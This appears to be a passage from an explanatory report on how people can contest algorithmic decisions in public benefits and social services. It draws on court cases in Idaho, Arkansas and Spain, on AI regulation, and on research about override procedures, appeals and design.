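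Due process protects benefits that a person is legally entitled to. A homeless client who loses a place in a queue for scarce housing therefore has a weaker claim than a disabled client whose existing care hours the state cuts. In child protection, parents normally get no hearing on the decision to investigate them, although they can go to court if the agency tries to remove their child.

Medicaid's rules are more specific. The state must usually send notice at least ten days before it cuts services, giving its reasons and the regulations it relied on. The client can examine the case file and the documents the state will use at the hearing. If the client asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, services generally continue until the hearing is decided. An advocate should explain that the state may try to recover the cost of those services if the client loses.

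### How Idaho's formula failed in court

A right to reasons can lead to disclosure of a faulty method, as it did in Idaho. Around 2011, the state introduced a tool to set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded a person's needs, and a statistical formula fitted to past records turned them into an annual budget. Some people's budgets fell by 20 or 30 percent, although their needs hadn't changed.

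When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the cuts, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The lawyers sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which grew to cover about 4,000 people, and the court made the state disclose the formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that temporarily protected people's budgets, because the state's notices hadn't properly explained the reductions. A client who learns only that their budget has fallen can't tell whether to dispute an assessor's answer, a need left out of the assessment or the formula.

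Once the lawyers' experts had the formula, they could examine how the state had built it. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because they were incomplete or had obvious errors, and had fitted the formula to the rest. Discarding bad records can be sensible, but the people whose records remain may differ from those whose records were removed. The state hadn't adequately checked whether the resulting budgets met people's needs.

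In 2016 the federal district court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets. The court required better explanations and regular testing, and found that people with developmental disabilities needed a suitable representative to help them appeal. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The ruling addressed the formula itself, which an assessor or hearing officer could not have fixed by correcting one client's answers.

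### How Arkansas cut home-care hours

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled and older people and used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care each person needed, up to 56 a week. The state then introduced a program that sorted people into 23 groups according to their answers to an assessment. Each group had a set number of hours, and nurses could no longer add more.

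Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and eat, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. The nurse who assessed her could only tell her that the computer had decided.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas found that small differences in the answers could move someone into a group with many fewer hours. They also learned that the supplier had programmed some conditions incorrectly, ignoring certain problems related to diabetes and miscoding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated.

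The clients in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* won on the more basic ground that the department hadn't adopted its new rule properly. State law required it to give the public proper notice of the rule and a chance to comment, and its notice hadn't made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. A county judge temporarily stopped the department from using the system on the people who sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. The judge struck down the rule in 2018.

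This helped many people who had never appealed. But a court that rejects a rule for lack of public notice doesn't decide whether the formula is accurate, and the agency may adopt it again after following the correct procedure. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system in 2019. The Idaho ruling required more of the state because it covered the tool's reliability as well as the procedure.

### Access to the source code

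Both American cases depended on lawyers obtaining the method through litigation. In Spain, the Civio Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for public transparency, obtained a right to see the method used by a program called BOSCO without representing any particular client. BOSCO applies fixed rules about matters such as income and household size to check whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio found that the program turned down some people who appeared to qualify, and asked the government for the source code in 2018.

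The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio because the public's interest in checking a program that decides on social rights outweighed the government's objections in this case. The right came from Spain's law on access to public information, so a counsellor or advocacy group can make a similar request in their own name.

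A programmer could use the source code to test whether BOSCO follows the law, but most applicants would learn very little from it about their own refusal. The CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet helps them by requiring an explanation the person can understand. An advocate may want both, for example to show from the code that the program mishandles all widows' applications and from the explanation that it mishandled a particular client's.

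An advocate who suspects discrimination could also ask an equality body to investigate. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the authority that supervises it. The documents would go to the equality body, not to the client.

### Newer American rules

Lawfare's workshop recommended that government contracts prohibit suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct challenges. It also recommended that, before using a system, agencies test the ways people can contest its decisions. The recommendations were a response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

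The Trump administration kept some safeguards for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. "Principal basis" is broader than "solely", so a system would still be covered if an official signed off on its output. But the memorandum applies to federal agencies, not to the state departments that run Medicaid, and clients can't normally sue to enforce it.

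State laws on AI vary widely. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that makes state agencies list their AI systems and assess them for unlawful discrimination. An advocate can use the list to find out that a system exists. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on AI in important decisions, including those about access to essential government services. It would have given people reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal with human review where feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Most clients challenging a state benefits agency still have stronger grounds in due process and the programme's own rules than in AI laws.

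### Why these duties are hard to put into practice

A legal right to an explanation doesn't specify what should appear on a caseworker's screen or in a client's letter. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, some of whom had helped develop European policy. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They then considered a French welfare-fraud algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency using it and an invented claimant it had flagged.

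The experts used the same words for different things. Some took "explanation" to mean an account of how the system works, while others took it to mean a justification for using it. Contesting a decision could mean going to court, using a mediator or ombudsman, or joining others to challenge the whole system. Some experts hadn't heard the term "contestability" before, and one preferred "redress".

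Responsibility was also unclear. A duty passes from the legislation to technical standards, national law, software developers and the agency, and its interpretation can change at each step. One expert feared that lawyers would focus on whether an application counted as high-risk and neglect the rights the law was meant to protect. Another pointed out that nobody had yet put the AI Act into practice. A frontline worker may know that the client has a right to an explanation but not know who can write one.

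Some difficulties would remain even with clearer rules. Members of the expert group behind the EU's principles for trustworthy AI said they had included explainability knowing it wasn't always fully achievable. One participant expected that agencies that did the job properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". That prospect gives agencies a reason to budget for reviews, but also an incentive to keep the process obscure.

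The experts thought that collective action was better suited to changing a bad policy, but that European law hadn't developed it enough. They also doubted that explanations and individual challenges could do much if an agency had designed its system mainly to punish people or aimed it disproportionately at vulnerable groups. Schmude and colleagues recommend public deliberation about a system's values while it is being designed, and more ways to resolve disputes outside court.

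The study's fourteen participants were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent everyone who applies these laws. The study also didn't observe real claimants or caseworkers. Its account of confused responsibilities is still plausible, because lawyers disagree even on when Article 86 starts to apply. One expert said people can't properly exercise their right to contest "without assistance" if there are no accessible channels outside court. The GDPR lets a client authorise someone to help, but it doesn't require the agency to provide or pay for that person.

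## How should contest procedures be designed for vulnerable clients?

Even when a client has someone to help her, the agency's procedure largely determines whether that help comes in time and can change the decision. Few researchers have compared procedures, and the evidence comes mostly from interviews, observation and the history of systems that went wrong.

### A framework for contestable AI

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses Alfrink's earlier framework for keeping a system open to challenge throughout its life. The framework lists five features for the system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The right-hand column below gives an example of each for a benefits agency.

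| Part of the framework | What it could mean in a benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | The program cannot stop a payment by itself |
| Feature: interactive control | A caseworker can correct an entry, add a fact or override a score |
| Feature: explanations | The client learns which facts counted and why the agency thinks the decision is right |
| Feature: human review on request | Someone with the power to change the decision discusses it with the client or an advocate |
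| Feature: tools for outside scrutiny | Advocates can read how the agency built and tested the system |
| Practice: safeguards before building | The agency assesses likely harms before committing itself |
| Practice: design that invites disagreement | Clients and workers argue about the target and inputs while these can still change |
| Practice: quality checks during development | Developers test for errors and bias |
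| Practice: quality checks after launch | The agency monitors results and studies corrections and appeals |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Staff learn what the system can and cannot do |
| Practice: third-party oversight | A regulator or independent group inspects the system |

Most of this fits social services well, especially human review and checks after launch. Interactive control suits caseworkers and advocates better than clients, many of whom lack the time or energy to experiment with a model. But the framework doesn't settle who pays the rent while a dispute is open, or what happens to a client who loses a home because someone else's challenge succeeded.

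It also rests mainly on theoretical work, as Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge. To explore it in practice, they made a two-minute video in which citizens dispute the mistakes of an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street. They showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed them. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles officials expect, but no one actually used the procedure that the video shows.

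### Should the agency use a score at all?

An agency can avoid the need to contest scores by not scoring its clients, although its staff can still make bad decisions. The Colorado trial suggests that a score can help child-protection teams make better decisions. Rotterdam, however, went back to randomly selecting people for fraud checks.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems and argues that the most important question is who bears the consequences of errors. Los Angeles County uses predictions to offer people help before they become homeless. If a prediction is wrong, the county spends money on someone who would have kept their home anyway. Michigan's MiDAS, an automated system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people, who bore most of the consequences.

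By this reasoning, using a score to offer extra help is easier to justify than using one to take money away. The distinction is less clear in child protection, where an agency may see a visit as help while the family sees it as a threat. Dedyaev's larger claim is that systems meant to support people turn into ways of controlling them, but six cases can't show how often this happens.

An agency can test a score before relying on it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how legal aid organisations, researchers and home-care nurses in Missouri did this from outside the agency. The nurses filled in assessments so that the group could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the care of 1,200 patients. An agency could run such a test more easily.

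### What happened when a needs assessment set payments

If the agency uses a score, it has to decide who may change the result and on what grounds. Australia's ban on overriding home-care levels is one extreme. A study of a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin shows how workers can get around such a ban.

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a non-profit agency that worked for the state, observing 80 team meetings and conducting 20 interviews. Caseworkers there had to complete the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). Its designers meant it to help people share information about a child and plan care. The state also used a program to determine from the ratings which mental health services a child should get, the level of foster care from 1 to 5, and how much the foster parents were paid.

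Caseworkers completed CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and then every six months. They relied on what foster parents told them about the child. Everyone knew that greater needs meant more money, and caseworkers and foster parents exaggerated them, partly because payments were low and the child would have to move again if the foster parents gave up. Some foster parents also demanded as much as they had received for a previous child. One supervisor described parents who had been paid $1,500 for one child and expected the same for the next.

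Workers also changed ratings to fit the places available. If the program recommended a residential centre but every centre was full, they adjusted the ratings to put the child in a group home or foster home. One child had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide care. CANS covered only the past 30 days, so workers raised the ratings in advance. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention.

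The agency's program director denied that this was gaming. She argued that all policy is contradictory, so workers "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". Her argument is a good defence of what they did for the child with the seasonal crises, whose needs were real, but a poor one for giving more money to foster parents who bargain harder.

Even well-meant changes to the ratings did harm, because children went to therapy they didn't need and the ratings stopped being a reliable record of their mental health. The payment rule was also perverse, because payments fell when a child improved. A supervisor said some devoted foster parents received half as much as others who made no effort.

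An override with a recorded reason would have let workers plan for the holiday crisis without falsifying the assessment. The state could also have set payments separately from the clinical ratings. It would then have needed another way to pay more for children whose care cost more, but foster parents and caseworkers would have had less reason to distort the information used to plan treatment.

### Does discretion bring back favouritism?

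The main objection to letting workers change results is that similar clients will be treated differently, sympathetic or pushy clients will do better, and people will learn which stories work. Evidence from Wisconsin and research on bail judges support this objection. But the manipulation in Wisconsin happened where the program's results were supposed to be binding. If overrides are forbidden, the people who fill in the form still have discretion over the answers, and that discretion is harder to see.

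The answers can also vary without anyone intending to cheat. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which therapists, who earned money by treating the needs they recorded, recorded more needs than caseworkers, who had to arrange services for each one. The same child could therefore get different results depending on who did the assessment.

Recording the reason for each override makes favouritism easier to detect, since a manager can compare how workers treated similar clients. But it discourages good overrides if only workers who disagree with the score have to give a reason, as in Poland. An agency could instead ask for a short reason in a random selection of all decisions, including those that follow the score.

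A second review can catch weak reasons before they affect a client. The Wisconsin agency had developed its own tool, 7ei, that built discussion into the process. A team scored each case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the caregivers' capacity, and tracked the changes over time without predicting an outcome. Only the person leading the meeting had to know the scoring criteria, so the others could concentrate on the family. If a score fell, the team consulted a clinical supervisor. The agency also linked the scores to case notes so managers could see the reasons for each score.

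Staff valued 7ei, but the evidence that it improved decisions comes mainly from their own accounts. The agency had also invested heavily in training and supervision, and a court could still reject what the team recommended. When a result is contested, the second reviewer should look at the evidence before learning what the first worker decided. Otherwise, the review may just confirm the original decision.

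### Why an override rate says little by itself

Managers may be tempted to judge a procedure by how often workers override results. Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 results and workers override 20 of them. That rate of 2 percent is consistent with at least three very different situations:

| | Wrong results | Errors that workers corrected | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers catch everything | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
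| Workers miss most errors | 200 | 20 | 180 results |
| Workers override the wrong cases | 20 | 0 | 20 results, plus 20 good ones that workers changed |

To tell them apart, the agency can take a random sample of 100 from the 980 results that workers accepted and have an independent reviewer assess those clients afresh. If workers caught everything, the reviewer will find no errors. If they missed 180, about 18 percent of the accepted results are wrong, so the reviewer should find around 18 errors in the sample. The agency can then estimate the total number of missed errors:

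980 × 18 / 100 ≈ 176

Workers would have caught about 20 of 196 errors, or 10 percent. The reviewer also has to check the 20 overrides to see whether workers changed good results, because the sample covers only results that workers accepted.

A sample without errors is encouraging but doesn't prove that there are none. If 20 of the 980 accepted results were wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 11 percent of the time. If the stakes are high, the agency should repeat the exercise or use a larger sample.

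The reviewer should start by interviewing the client again rather than by checking the completed form. Rerunning the Wisconsin program on the exaggerated ratings would have produced the same payments without revealing the exaggeration. Another interview can be a burden, so clients should be free to refuse it. The agency should correct any mistakes it finds. Having two reviewers assess some of the same clients would show how often experts disagree.

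This method works best when a reviewer can determine the right result, such as how many hours of home help someone needs. For a forecast, such as the chance that a child will be removed from home, the reviewer can only check the facts and judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### Who should start the process?

Appeals usually begin when a client objects. This saves the agency work, but it favours people who open their letters, understand them and expect someone to listen. Similarly, the civil servants in Amsterdam said that wealthier neighbourhoods report rubbish more often and get better service as a result. Some feared that acting on individual complaints about AI would give resourceful people even more influence.

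Amsterdam's parking checks offer another model. Camera cars read number plates using image-recognition software. If the city has no record of a permit or a payment within five minutes of the scan, an employee of the company that runs the system looks at four photographs to check whether the software misread the plate or the driver was, for example, unloading. If there is any doubt, an inspector goes to the car by scooter. After the city issues a fine, the driver can view photographs online and has six weeks to appeal.

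A benefits agency has even more reason to check a result before acting on it, because losing rent money is far worse than getting a parking fine. The checks would take longer, since a client's file is harder to assess than four photographs, so an agency could reserve them for decisions that cut help, demand money or accuse someone of fraud. Clients would still need the right to object, because the agency's checks will miss some errors.

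### Should help continue during a dispute?

If a disabled man's care stops while he appeals, he may go into hospital or a nursing home before he wins. Continuing his care during the appeal prevents this and gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. Dedyaev argues that an effective appeal procedure forces an agency to bear part of the cost of its errors. The main argument against continuing help is that some clients will appeal hopeless cases to delay a cut, leaving less money for others.

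Under Medicaid, the state may try to recover the cost of services continued during an appeal if the client loses. This can discourage good appeals. If the disputed help costs $300 a month and a hearing takes four months, the client risks owing $1,200. A poor client may accept a wrong decision rather than take that risk. An agency could limit recovery to cases in which the client lied.

This rule doesn't help someone who has never received the service. An older person who was given too little home care, for instance, may need a temporary increase during the review. In housing, keeping a home empty during a dispute would make another homeless person wait, so it may be fairer to let the next person move in and promise the client a later vacancy if the challenge succeeds.

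### Time and protection for workers

Contesting results takes time that few caseworkers have. Case managers at the Wisconsin agency each had about 20 cases, and most left within two years, which is roughly how long it takes to learn the job. Another algorithm there referred children who might be at risk of sex trafficking to a specialist team. The team received many more cases but no extra resources, so the children who most needed its help got too little attention.

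A right to human review could fail in the same way. If clients contest 50 results a month and each review takes three hours, the agency needs about one full-time reviewer. It should fund that post before launching the system. Otherwise, reviewers will have to rush or let cases pile up.

Group decisions can reduce the fear of blame. *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) studied the trained model for allocating housing that Kuo and colleagues had examined. At regular case conferences, workers and service providers discussed a few clients whose scores seemed wrong. One worker said, "It's not just one person making a decision."

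A conference also lets people compare several clients who need the same home, which a single caseworker can't do. But it helps only the clients whose workers bring their cases, so the agenda should include some cases chosen at random. The agency should also promise not to discipline a worker who recorded reasonable grounds for an override, even if the outcome is bad.

### What should clients see?

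One worker in Tang and colleagues' study avoided telling people they were "not qualified" for housing. The worker apologised instead and said that too many people were waiting. This is kinder and may well be true, but a client who hears it won't know that a low score was involved or that there might be something to correct.

At a minimum, a client should learn what the agency decided, which facts it used, how to dispute them and whom to call. An advocate may need a fuller explanation or an interface for exploring the score. The agency should offer to go through the facts in person, because some clients can't read well or may find their own file distressing.

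Seeing the facts can also prompt clients to give information that the first interview missed. A worker told Tang and colleagues that some people say no when asked about domestic violence, then realise as they tell their story that they were abused. But a letter that mentions abuse could put someone in danger if the violent partner opens it, so the agency should ask clients how they want to receive such information before sending anything.

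### Learning from successful challenges

A successful challenge may reveal a fault that affects many other people. Amsterdam's civil servants wanted citizens' reports to reach developers, but the system for passing on problems accepted reports only from staff, and the city had no way to use citizens' reports to retrain its models. It also had no established process for updating software when a newly elected government changed a policy.

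It would be better for agencies to use challenges to find other clients affected by the same error than to retrain the model automatically on every successful challenge. If three clients show that the same data source recorded a stranger's debts as theirs, the agency should search for everyone else whose records came from that source. Automatic retraining would be risky because the model would learn most from people who had help to complain, and in a place like the Wisconsin agency it might learn from manipulated ratings.

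The people who run a service also need access to the data. The Wisconsin agency had to enter its cases in a state system but couldn't download them to examine its own practice. A contractor in that position may see the same mistake repeatedly without being able to show how common it is.

### Involving workers and clients in design

Workers and clients often notice faults before developers do. Two service providers who helped design Tang and colleagues' study collected 45 accounts of how the housing model had harmed people. The researchers grouped the accounts into seven recurring failures, such as poor proxies and the lack of a way to contest a score. They turned each failure into a comic strip to include people who had trouble reading, and used invented characters to protect people's privacy.

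Researchers discussed the comics with 22 people: eleven who were or had been homeless, eight workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. One man recognised his own problem in a story about missing data, because he had come from another county and the local system had no records of him. A worker suggested using records from medical teams that treat people on the street, since many homeless people avoid hospitals. Some workers had already written their own assessment questions and hoped to use them to challenge scores.

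Participants said the cards helped them understand why the model failed. The study tested the cards as a way to explain failures and gather ideas, so it can't show that participation leads to a better model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI* project is developing the approach further with social service organisations.

Participation can also leave clients out. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025), 27 social service practitioners helped design a tool that uses a language model to draft reports and suggest plans, and another 24 tried it with anonymised case files. Senior staff worried that junior workers would lose the ability to think through a case. The practitioners were well placed to judge whether the tool saved time, but only clients could have said whether the reports described their lives fairly.

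The civil servants in Amsterdam warned that consultations tend to attract the same confident people, who represent only themselves. They suggested paying participants and going to places people already visit. Tang and colleagues did both, meeting homeless participants in churches they trusted and paying everyone $60. Some civil servants also thought the government shouldn't use participation to avoid responsibility for its own choices.

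### When to drop a tool

Participation has little point if the agency has already ruled out abandoning the system. Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, including fixed rules and trained models, and found that organisations had dropped the algorithm in 24 cases. This shows that abandonment is a realistic outcome, although it can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed because the researchers chose well-documented cases.

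Most of the organisations that dropped an algorithm did so voluntarily. Oregon's Department of Human Services spent four years piloting a model to screen reports of child abuse, then stopped using it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Court challenges took much longer. The lawyers in the Idaho case worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. In Michigan, it took nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse the single administrative decision that started MiDAS.

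Johnson and colleagues also found that organisations were less likely to fix a problem or drop an algorithm when they dealt with critics privately. An advocate who wins a quiet exception for one client may therefore do little to help other clients. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* analysed 43 disputes and found that successes were often partial or reversible. It recommends continued pressure after an organisation promises to change.

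Dropping a tool doesn't undo its earlier decisions. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation never reconsidered those decisions. The Arkansas department paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others got no compensation. By contrast, British exam boards withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. The Idaho settlement also guaranteed that people whose budgets the formula had cut would keep receiving their original amounts.

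Before launch, an agency should decide what would make it suspend the system, how staff would make decisions during the suspension and how it would find the people affected. To find them, it will need a dated copy of each client's inputs and result. If it deletes those records when it switches the system off, it may have no way of knowing whose decisions to reopen.
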